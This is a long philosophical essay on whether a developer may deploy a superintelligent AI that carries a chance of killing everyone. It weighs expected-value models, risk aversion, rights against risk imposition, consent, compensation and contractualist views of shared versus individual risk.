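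Pettigrew then argues that morality may require everyone to choose this cautiously. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers can't consult the others before a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would want to turn back and five would want to go on, and he thinks she should turn back. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a later version of the paper, he says many people will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the assumptions behind it, and he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

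Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a donor who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious the donor is, a donation that shifts probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than one that shifts the same amount to extinction. They also doubt that extinction would come about peacefully, and think trying to bring it about could make terrible futures more likely. In the climbers' case, they suggest the leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent.

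This seems a convincing answer to the practical conclusion, though it doesn't refute the calculation. If an aligned AI could leave a few people in control of everyone else forever, deployment could have a worse result than extinction, which a risk-averse person also has to consider.

Another objection to Buchak's rule is that it can lead people to choose badly over time. Suppose Sheila must choose again the next day, between 49 species for certain and a reserve that has 100 species exactly when the first risky reserve has none. If she chooses the safe option on both days, she sees 98 species. If she takes both risks, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan for them together and take both risks. If she doesn't know, the same kind of bad luck can affect people who maximise expected utility, when new evidence changes their minds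 between two bets.

### Pascal's wager and one-in-two risks

Expected-value reasoning has a bad reputation partly because of what it implies about tiny probabilities. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that because heaven would be infinitely good, even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet. In a modern version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow by magic. However little you believe him, he can name a reward so large that handing it over has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of a vast good outweigh a certain, substantial good.

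A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, or ten billion if we include 10^16 possible future people. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates of how many people could live in the future would give trillions of expected deaths even at a risk of 10^−30. Häggström thinks crossing the street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. He therefore won't call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden on the basis of expected deaths alone.

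Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help much with the risks that AI researchers usually discuss, which Häggström himself puts well into double-digit percentages. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million must still decide what to do about a 10% or 50% chance of mass fatality. At a 50% risk, expected value favours launching even if success would be only slightly more than twice as good as never launching, so the calculation doesn't depend on an enormous benefit.

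The charge of fanaticism has more force when a small chance of an enormous prize is set against near-certain loss. If utility has no ceiling, a large enough prize would justify even a 99.9999% risk of extinction, as infinite wealth does in Jones's model with logarithmic utility. This is the same kind of bet as the stranger's offer, except that the stake is the whole world instead of a wallet. Bankman-Fried also told Cowen that expected-value mathematics works well only while the numbers are finite, and that nobody has a good account of what to do when they aren't.

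### When nobody knows the probability

The models also treat the risk as a known number, except for Bostrom's version with safety tests. That version starts from seven equally weighted risks, which average exactly 50% only because of the numbers he chose. Someone with equally little evidence could choose a set that averages 10%.

Physicists faced a similar problem when some of them worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but ended their report, dated 1946, by recommending further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The test had already gone ahead in July 1945. The physicists at least had equations for nuclear reactions, but nobody has an equivalent theory of what a superintelligent system would do, so a risk estimate of 10% or 50% rests mostly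 on judgement about arguments and on the behaviour of much weaker systems.

Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the unknown mixture explains this, because someone who thinks the chance of red is below 50% should think the chance of black is above 50%.

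One way to allow for ambiguity aversion is to use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value within that range. Suppose we know only that a launch has between a 1% and a 50% chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, the lowest expected value of launching is 700 years of life, far more than the 40 without a launch, so even an ambiguity-averse person would launch. They would refuse only if the range extended above 97%. With future years discounted at 3%, they would refuse if the range extended above 44%, even if their best guess were 10%. So ambiguity aversion can reverse the decision, but only if the top of the range is above the limit for a known risk.

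Maximin is much stricter. It ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of launching is that everyone dies immediately, and the worst outcome of not launching is that people live out ordinary lives, maximin forbids the launch at any risk above zero.

In a well-known 1975 objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Since the plane might crash, under maximin they should keep the dull job, however safe the flight is. Strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe, have the same problem, and they can also forbid every option at once. A world without superintelligence might be destroyed in a nuclear war. If we count that possibility,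 building superintelligence and not building it have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

A more moderate principle would apply only to irreversible disasters that have a realistic chance of happening, and only when a safer course is available. It would allow the flight to Chicago and still count heavily against a launch with a 10% risk. But we would have to decide what counts as a realistic chance, so the principle would still depend on rough estimates of probability.

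Maximising expected value can itself favour delay when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% risk of killing everyone, and a year of testing would show which. With future years discounted at 3%, never launching is worth about 18 present years to the average person and launching now about 16. Testing for a year and then launching only if the risk is 10% is worth about 23. But if every year of life counts equally, the developer would launch whatever the test showed, because even at 90% risk a launch would give people 140 expected years instead of 40.

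## Rights and consent: may one party impose the risk on everyone?

A climber who accepts a 10% chance of dying to reach a summit may be foolish, but she is risking her own life. Forcing a stranger up the same route at gunpoint is much worse, even if the stranger enjoys the view as much as she does. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that the rule of maximising expected utility makes no moral distinction between the two cases. The rule treats people only as bearers of utility, so a large enough gain for one person can always justify a loss for another.

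A hypothetical AI system, safer than most of those in the calculations so far, has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once and a 90% chance of giving everyone the 1,400-year life in Bostrom's model. Its developer launches it without asking anyone. The launch means 820 million expected deaths, but it raises the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 1,260. Launching is much better than never launching in terms of expected life-years, so an objection has to rest on something else.

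### The heart patient and the taxi

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live for several more months. A bypass operation might kill the patient during surgery, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends largely on how the patient feels about risk and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available.

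Heart surgery and an AI launch are alike in that doing nothing is also deadly and the people in danger are mostly the ones who stand to gain. They differ in who decides. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends starting the analysis by identifying who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides. The heart patient does all three. A surgeon who operated on a sleeping man without his consent because the odds were good would probably go to prison, even if the man's health improved. In a launch, everyone bears the risk and many people may benefit, but a few people in a company or a government decide. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch might also gain disproportionate profits and glory.

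Humanity also differs from a single patient because different launch dates would be best for different people. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. His formula suggests that if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, someone with less than about 19 years left to live does best with an immediate launch. Someone with 60 years left would wait nearly 15 years, until the risk had fallen to 23%. Any date a developer picks will therefore be too early or too late for billions of people.

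Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours deploying earlier, since the worst off have less to lose and often can't wait. That is a serious reason to hurry, and people who want to delay owe the dying an answer. But a surgeon may not operate on a whole ward because one patient needs an operation, and the needs of the worst off likewise don't entitle a developer to impose the risk on everyone.

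Häggström has a different analogy. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You politely decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. (OpenAI released it the day after the date on Häggström's paper, without disaster, which is also what would usually happen at a risk of several percent.)

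He points out three differences himself. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the possible gains and losses are far larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has. That seems right about the unknown probability and the failure to ask, but it is less clear about the stakes. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death is an expected loss of nearly five months, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. Jumping the bridge is therefore a terrible bet even without any principle about consent, whereas Bostrom argues that superintelligence is a good bet.

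A better test would give the passengers a strong reason to cross. Suppose they all have a slowly progressing fatal disease, a hospital across the water can cure it, and the jump has a 10% chance of killing them. They might well say yes if the driver asked. If he accelerates without asking, or after one of them has said no, he seems to wrong them even if the car lands safely. His passengers at least chose to get into a taxi and could ask him to let them out, while people who object to the launch of a superintelligence have no way to opt out of the risk.

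### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Philosophers often discuss the ethics of imposing risk using a case in which nobody gets hurt. While B is asleep, A puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger, exposing B to a 17% risk of death. The chamber is empty, and B never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks A's act has the usual marks of a rights infringement: the pleasure it brings could never justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. The developer's launch is similar, but it exposes everyone alive to a 10% risk of death.

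It is harder to say what B has lost. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that risks are not harms. Suppose a quarter of the men exposed to some toxin at work fall ill. Each man either has the physical traits that make him vulnerable or doesn't, so the 25% reflects our ignorance about him and has no effect on what will happen to him. Likewise, an AI system either would kill us or wouldn't, and the 10% reflects its developers' ignorance. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe people's rights, because we have an interest in the security of our lives as well as in staying alive.

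If there is such a right, its limits are hard to set, as Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If every risk to others violates their rights, ordinary life is forbidden. Even making toast, in Smith's example, carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. But if no risk violates anyone's rights, then A did not violate B's. Smith shows that counting only risks above some threshold as violations doesn't work well either. If the threshold is one in 500,000, and A chooses at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, B's risk is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but it still seems outrageous for A to pull the trigger.

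Nozick suggested that acceptable risks are those from activities that are valuable to society or a normal and important part of people's lives, such as driving and running trains. Smith doubts this, since making toast would be just as acceptable if hardly anyone did it, and Russian roulette would be no more acceptable if it were a village tradition. Nozick's suggestion gives a mixed answer about the launch, because it might be more valuable to society than trains, but nobody's ordinary life depends on being free to launch a superintelligence.

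The difficulty of setting the threshold above which a risk infringes a right matters less here than it does for small risks such as making toast. The launch's 10% risk of death is above any plausible threshold, so if people have any right against risk, the launch infringes that right for all 8.2 billion of them. The developer then needs a justification strong enough to override it.

McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts by observing that some risks require the consent of the person who bears them and others don't. Smith reports that McCarthy treats every risk to others, however small, as infringing a right, but allows the infringement when the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. For example, if you urgently need a drug to save your life and have no time to ask its owner, you may take some. A defender of the launch could say that it offers each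 person far more years of life than it puts at risk. But people killed by the launch lose the years of life it was supposed to give them, whereas the drug's owner loses only some property. Steigleder, who also thinks most rights can be overridden, gives a more important right priority over a less important one, and no right is more important than the right to life.

Even Nozick, who comes close to treating rights as absolute, leaves open whether people may infringe them to avert what he calls "catastrophic moral horror". Yudkowsky's case for accepting a 50% risk seems to need an exception of this kind, because he expects the alternative to be an AI that kills everyone. Ordinary ageing is a less clear case for an exception. It kills more people than any war has, but few people think this gives doctors the right to experiment on people without their consent.

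### Bad luck, hidden traps and normal outcomes

Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" considers a case in which harm does follow. She turns on her stove, and by an unlikely accident this causes her neighbour's death. Thomson says it was permissible for her to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that both can't be true, since turning on the stove was how she caused it. Either way, the case doesn't support the developer's decision to deploy. Turning on the stove was permissible because a death was so unlikely, and a 10% chance of death is not unlikely in that sense.

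Thomson also thought that what a person ought to do depends on the actual facts, even those nobody could have known at the time. On this view, a developer who launches despite a 10% risk and kills no one has broken no duty against killing. But nobody deciding whether to launch can follow this rule, because the outcome is still unknown, and if the system killed everyone, no one would be left to apply it afterward.

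John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, therefore judges risks by what a reasonable person would believe after investigating with proper care. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work, finds his criticism of Thomson persuasive and reports that he wants us to give risks their gravest description. That would presumably mean calling the launch a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, even if the developer calls it a product release with some remaining uncertainty.

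Oberdiek also thinks that people exposed to a risk lose something even when nobody gets hurt, because the risk closes off options that used to be safe and so reduces their control over their own lives. If a farmer hides traps in a field that walkers have a right to cross, a walker who gets across unhurt has still lost a safe path. The launch leaves no safe option, because no one can move out of range. A defender could answer that old age was going to close off all these options anyway, and that a successful launch would open far more than it closed. That answer has some force, but it treats autonomy as a quantity of options, and people usually also want to choose which dangers they face for the sake of which options.

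Smith's own solution is to measure risk both by how probable a harm is and by whether it would need a special explanation. If a neighbour died because A made toast, we would want to know what went wrong, perhaps faulty wiring or a gas leak. If B died in the game with 100,000 revolvers, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in one of them. Smith proposes that we have a right against risks of harm that would need no special explanation, however improbable the harm. He adds, more tentatively, that when harm does need one, outside factors reduce the responsibility of the person whose action led to it.

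Smith doesn't discuss AI, but his test gives a fairly clear answer about the launch. If a developer estimates a 10% chance that its system will kill everyone, and it then does, the outcome would need no special explanation. A developer who was confident in its alignment methods could say that a failure would take some extraordinary fault, but it couldn't easily say so while also estimating the risk at 10%.

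### Does driving to work show that the objection is hypocritical?

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in rights can't consistently oppose building AGI. We risk running someone over when we drive to work and giving people flu when we talk to them, so he concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself. He says that anyone who argues about how much risk is acceptable has already conceded to consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter.

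He is right that an unqualified right against risk is hopeless, and Steigleder and Nozick would agree. But the launch would impose a far larger risk than traffic does. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.2 million a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. At that rate, the world's traffic would take nearly 700 years to kill as many people as the launch would be expected to kill in a day. A single commute adds almost nothing to the number of road deaths.

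Someone can care about numbers without being a consequentialist. Most people who believe in a right not to be hit think that a punch violates it and a tap on the shoulder doesn't. They can argue about how hard a blow has to be to violate the right without accepting that a punch is fine whenever enough spectators enjoy it. Similarly, probability can help settle whether an act infringes a right, while the right still limits which benefits can justify the act.

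Steigleder suggests a way to distinguish driving from the launch. He gives everyone a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. An activity is allowed if a general ban on it would restrict people's freedom too much. If general permission would endanger people's well-being too much, anyone who wants to do it needs a sufficient reason. Banning cars, toasters and conversation would make it almost impossible to lead a life of one's own, but banning the launch of a superintelligence would leave nearly everyone as free as they are now, so the launch seems to be the kind of activity that needs a sufficient reason.

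Hansson's answer, from earlier work, is that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that an equitable system of risk-taking can override it if the system works to the advantage of each person exposed. Driving comes fairly close. You put me at risk and I put you at risk, we both gain from having roads, and traffic laws, licences and compulsory insurance bind us both. (It is less fair to people who never travel by road and still breathe the exhaust.)

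The launch lacks this reciprocity, because ordinary people don't expose the developer to anything comparable. Whether it works to each person's advantage depends on who gets the medicine. Suppose only half the world's population gets it, and the other half keep their ordinary 40 years if they survive. Average life expectancy still rises from 40 years to 648, so a person who maximises the total would launch. But each person in the excluded half drops from 40 expected years to 36. Under Hansson's rule, their objection is decisive, however much the other half gains.

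Guaranteed treatment for everyone would remove that objection, but some people might still do better by waiting. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A launch in ten years would then carry a 3.5% risk, and a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has only about a 1% chance of dying before then, so waiting cuts her total risk of death by more than half. An eighty-year-old, however, will probably die before the launch. Hansson's rule was designed for small risks that many people impose on each other over a lifetime, where losses from some risks can be offset by gains from others. It isn't obvious how the rule applies to a single event that is good for the eighty-year-old and bad for the twenty-year-old, though it does rule out deciding by adding up their gains and losses.

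### Who would have to agree?

All these accounts let a person accept a risk that others would otherwise have no right to impose. Medicine usually requires informed consent, which means that the patient understands the danger and may refuse. Häggström thinks this requirement can't simply be extended to a technology that affects everybody. If each person may refuse, each has a veto, and no large project could ever go ahead. If people may not refuse, then according to an earlier paper by Hansson the arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

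The veto would almost certainly block the launch. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, we would expect about eight objectors in a population of 8.2 billion, and the chance of having none would be about 0.03%. About a quarter of people are also under fifteen, too young to give informed consent to something like this.

Häggström therefore settles for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and says we currently have none of this. He thinks consent matters even if nobody dies, because success would still upend the labour market and most of the rest of society. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper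 doesn't mention consent. Bostrom could reply that his paper is about what would be good for people and recommends no policy. But even a doctor who knows a good deal about what would be good for a patient needs the patient's consent.

A majority vote is a much weaker protection than a veto. If 60% of humanity voted for the launch, it would still impose a 10% risk of death on about 3.3 billion people who had voted against it or hadn't voted, which amounts to 330 million expected deaths among them. Democracies impose some risks on unwilling minorities, such as those from nuclear power stations, but most also have constitutional rights that limit what majorities can do to the people they outvote. The world also has no electorate. The leading companies are American, and Americans are about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. So a vote seems necessary, but it may not be enough.

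The vote could also go the other way, and a majority that refused the launch would leave people who are already dying without a treatment they might have accepted the risk to get. Defenders of a right against risk usually think that failing to rescue someone is less serious than endangering them, so they wouldn't consider this outcome as bad for the losing side as a launch that endangers people who voted against it.

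### What people say when asked

Häggström writes that polls suggest a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. One article he cites, from *Time* in February 2025, reports a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. In that poll, 60% favoured banning the development of smarter-than-human AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

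In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence that month. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. A launch that experts agreed had a 10% chance of killing everyone would therefore fail the safety condition even with strong public support. The statement is only a sentence or so long, and leaves open whose support counts and how to measure it.

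These results are evidence against a developer's claim that the public is eager to take the risk, but they don't show what risk people would accept. Almost anyone will agree that a dangerous product should be safe before it goes on sale, and a question about proof of safety leaves out what people might lose by waiting for it. Organisations that want restrictions commissioned both polls, which covered two rich countries with about 5% of the world's population. In Jones's models, poorer people have more to gain from a gamble on rapid growth, so opinion in Britain and the United States may differ from opinion elsewhere. A more useful survey would present the 10% risk and the long life together, include what waiting would achieve, and cover many countries.

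### Would people have agreed?

Decker thinks we already know that everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality" if offered it, since they accept a risk of death every day for lesser pleasures. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if asked.

Hypothetical consent does justify some things. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would obviously want to live, but only because she can't ask the victim. If the patient is awake, she has to ask, and she can't overrule a refusal by explaining that a sensible patient would have agreed. Like the awake patient, most of the people the launch would endanger can be asked.

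The prediction is also poorly supported. Decker doesn't say how large the risk would be, and people who cross a road for an ice cream accept far less than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Häggström's opposite guess, that most people would reject even a 1% risk, is equally untested. Bostrom adds that what people say may not match their interests, because they may misjudge the danger or care more about a grandchild than about their own prospects. That gives a developer a reason to inform people better. A developer that instead treats every refusal as a mistake is acting on its own view of what is good for people, and can no longer appeal to their consent.

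Decker admits that the people who would come into existence in a world without AGI would refuse the deal. He sets this aside because of the non-identity problem, which leaves no fixed group to offer the deal to. Children are a more awkward case for him because they already exist, they have the most years of ordinary life to lose, and the adults who would decide for them may want the treatment for themselves.

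### Paying people for the risk

When people can't agree to a risk in advance, the law often allows the activity and makes whoever runs it pay for the damage. McCarthy notes that a person who imposes a risk on someone and harms them owes them compensation, at least in some cases. Drivers carry insurance for this reason. Money can support a victim's family, though it doesn't make up for the death.

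If the launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. If it killed a billion people, survivors would have valid claims, but no developer or insurer could meet them. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones uses for the United States, a billion deaths would come to $10 quadrillion, many times the world's annual output. A developer can therefore take this risk knowing that it will never have to pay for most of the harm it might cause.

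The alternative is to pay people for bearing the risk, before anyone knows how the launch will turn out. At the same $10 million value of life, compensation for a 10% risk of death would be about $1 million for each American, or about $340 trillion in total, roughly eleven years of the country's output. This is probably too low, because the $10 million comes from people's choices about very small risks, and most people would want more than a thousand times as much for a 10% chance of death as for a 0.01% chance.

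A defender might say that 1,220 extra expected years of life are generous compensation for the risk. But the developer decides what compensation is enough and imposes the risk without the agreement of the people who bear it. We wouldn't accept that from someone who demolished a house and left the owner a cheque for thirty times its value. The owner might be delighted, and might well have sold for less, but it was her house, and she might have had reasons for staying that whoever demolished it knew nothing about.

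Nozick thought people who forbid a risky act could owe compensation too, to the person they forbid. In his example, people forbid an epileptic to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. They gain safety and he loses something most people rely on, so Nozick thinks they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. Here the person forbidden to act would be the developer, but it seems at least as natural to extend the principle to the people the AI's medicine would have saved. A public that stopped the launch for its own safety would then owe the old and the sick compensation, most fittingly a much larger effort to treat ageing and disease by ordinary means.

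## Equal chances and certain deaths: justifying the risk to each person

In 2026 a reader of Bostrom's paper proposed a hypothetical deal to him in which launching an AI would give 3% of humanity a 1,400-year life but certainly kill the other 97%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means about 7.95 billion deaths and 246 million very long lives. The survivors would live 344 billion years in total, compared with 328 billion if everyone lived an ordinary 40 more years, so a planner who counted only life-years would accept the deal.

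Bostrom's simplest model scores this deal the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The reader thought almost anyone would find the deal reprehensible, and that Bostrom's gamble was worse still for people who care even slightly about future generations, since the deal's 246 million survivors could have descendants. To head off easy objections, the reader was willing to pick the 3% who would survive at random, or to pick whole clusters of families and friends to keep them together.

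Bostrom replied that his model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out much, including how benefits and losses are distributed. That fairly describes his claim, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same feature at lower risks. When Bostrom's formula recommends launching at a 32% risk, it would equally recommend killing 32% of people outright so that the other 68% could live longer.

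Bostrom also said there may be reasons to treat a lottery that involves going out and killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. That distinction is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, but a developer who launches a system does more than allow progress. The distinction also weakens if nobody has to go out and kill the losers. If the AI's medicine worked on 3% of people and poisoned everyone else, few people would find that much better than the original lottery.

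His most interesting reply was that a random draw gives everyone the same chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some people care about both. The reader didn't think this justified the gamble. Whether it does depends on how a risk can be justified to the people who bear it, which philosophers dispute.

### What each person could reject

A total of life-years doesn't show who loses them. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, consider the people affected one at a time. On their theory, an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, and people may object only on their own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualism requires saving Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint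 nearly as strong as hers.

Suppose everybody knows which 3% would survive the launch. Each of the others can object that it will kill them. In life-years, their complaint is smaller than the survivors' complaint against not launching, since each of them would lose 40 years, while each survivor would otherwise miss 1,360. To reject the launch, a contractualist has to give extra weight to whoever would end up worst off, or deny that missing a very long life is as bad as losing an ordinary one, and most people would probably do both.

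We rarely know in advance who will gain and who will lose from a choice, and contractualists disagree about what to do when we don't. On the ex ante reading, each person compares their own prospects beforehand, so a small chance of death gives them only a small complaint. On the ex post reading, complaints depend on how people end up. If someone is going to die, that person has the complaint of someone who dies, even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

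### A million children and a hundred miners

Scanlon originally took the ex post reading. He has since changed his mind, and credits an early version of Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. Three are possible, and doctors can produce only one:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed.
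- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, with each child's luck independent of the others'.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and fails for 1,000 whose names the doctors already know.

On the ex post reading, the doctors should choose Vaccine 1. Under Vaccine 2 about 1,000 children will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. A child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks the doctors should choose Vaccine 2. He asks what we would want for one child, say Ann, if we cared about nobody else. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. The same goes for each of the other children. If the doctors choose Vaccine 2, they can tell every family, whatever happens, that they did what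 was best for their child on the evidence they had. They couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3, so Frick ranks it last.

An AI launch that raises everyone's expected years of life looks like Vaccine 2 with a much higher risk. On the ex ante reading, even choosing the 3% at random might be justifiable if people cared only about years of life, because everyone would have 42 expected years instead of 40.

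Rüger accepts that Frick's argument is appealing but thinks it depends too much on ignorance. Suppose a test shows that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 children, and then a computer fault erases their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child again has a 0.1% risk, so Frick must now allow a vaccine he would have ruled out while the names were known, even though the same children would die in both cases.

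Rüger illustrates the point with a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one ordinary and 25 reinforced. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected outcome is slightly better if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52), so on Frick's view you should let him kill whoever is inside. But this sacrifices one person to spare 25 others a modest harm, and contractualists set out to forbid such trades.

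Suppose an AI's treatment for ageing would kill everyone with a certain combination of genes, about a third of us, and nobody has tested for it. The launch might be justifiable to each person only until someone publishes a list of who would die. A developer would then have a reason not to find out. Frick can partly answer this worry, because he defends going ahead without knowing who would die only when finding out would be too expensive. It still seems odd that the deaths should be easier to justify because a test is expensive.

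In Frick's other main case, Jones is trapped in a mine and will die without help. For the same money, the company could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 future workers from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since each worker could complain of at most a two-percentage-point difference in risk. He thinks the ex post reading wrongly favours the two unnamed miners. Rüger replies that it need not, because nobody knows that two will die. The chance of at least two preventable deaths is only about 60%, and anyone applying the ex post view sensibly would take that into account. Rüger cites Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, for a similar account and for doubts about whether a life matters more because we know whose it is.

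With 1,000 future workers, rescuing Jones would result in about 20 deaths. Frick admits that his theory goes too far in this case, and says we should also consider how much life is lost overall. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly thinks ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not provide a complete ethics of risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation, since it's hard to see what complaint they have left if the risk was justified to them beforehand.

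The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks the whole project fails. In a passage Rüger quotes, she points out that "no conduct, judged ex ante, is certain to harm others", since even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire. If the eventual victim's complaint is always decisive, contractualism forbids ordinary life, just as an unlimited right against risk would. If other considerations can override that complaint, we have to let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious risk to a few, which contractualists reject. Fried seems to be right about roads and factories, and Frick's concession about the 1,000 miners brings him closer to her view. But someone who accepts such trades for a one-in-a-million risk can still ask for a much better justification for a 32% risk.

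### The same 32%, spread differently

An AI could expose everyone to a 32% risk of death in very different ways. It might offer everyone a treatment that has an independent 32% chance of killing each person. The expected death toll would then be about 2.62 billion, and the actual toll would almost certainly be within 130,000 of the expected one. Or there might be a 32% chance that the system attacks humanity and kills all 8.2 billion people, and a 68% chance that nobody dies.

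| How the risk falls | Each person's risk, as far as anyone knows | Chance that somebody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on each person | 32% | practically 100% | 2.6 billion |
| On everyone together | 32% | 32% | 2.6 billion |
| On a fixed group nobody can identify | 32% | 100% | 2.6 billion |
| On a published list of people | 100% for those listed, 0% for the rest | 100% | 2.6 billion |

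On the ex ante reading, only the published list differs from the other cases. In the other three, each person has the same prospect, 952 expected years if the AI is launched and 40 if it never is.

On the ex post reading, when people face independent risks, someone is almost certain to die and so to have a full-strength complaint. When they share one risk, there is a 68% chance that nobody will have such a complaint. If we discount the complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, it is 32% as strong as a complaint against certain death, the same as on the ex ante reading. The two readings therefore disagree about an AI that would kill some of us, but agree about one that would kill everyone or no one.

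Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give a reason for treating shared risks differently. They imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can treat two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. A safe medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. A risky one would give one child full sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get the better result. The risky medicine therefore has a higher expected value for each child, 0.825. But Teresa cares about the worse off, so if she knew which child would be severely impaired, she would choose the safe medicine for his sake, whether he was Adam or Bill. Since she already knows she would choose it with full information, they argue that she should choose it now.

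The same reasoning counts against the lottery for the 3%. Someone who would refuse to kill 97% of people to benefit a named 3% would refuse once the winners were known, whoever they were, and so should refuse beforehand. The reasoning also counts against the independent 32% risk, provided that we would refuse to kill 2.6 billion identified people so that 5.6 billion others could live for 1,400 years.

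Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. We would launch the AI if we knew it would work for everyone, and wouldn't if we knew it would kill everyone, so asking what we would do with full information doesn't tell us what to do now. This gives Bostrom's remark about unequal outcomes more force than the reader allowed. Someone can consistently reject the lottery and accept a shared gamble, because in the gamble nobody lives longer at the expense of those who die. The reader can still reply that extinction also destroys the future. For people who care enough about later generations, that will outweigh the unfairness of the lottery, but the slight concern the reader had in mind is not enough.

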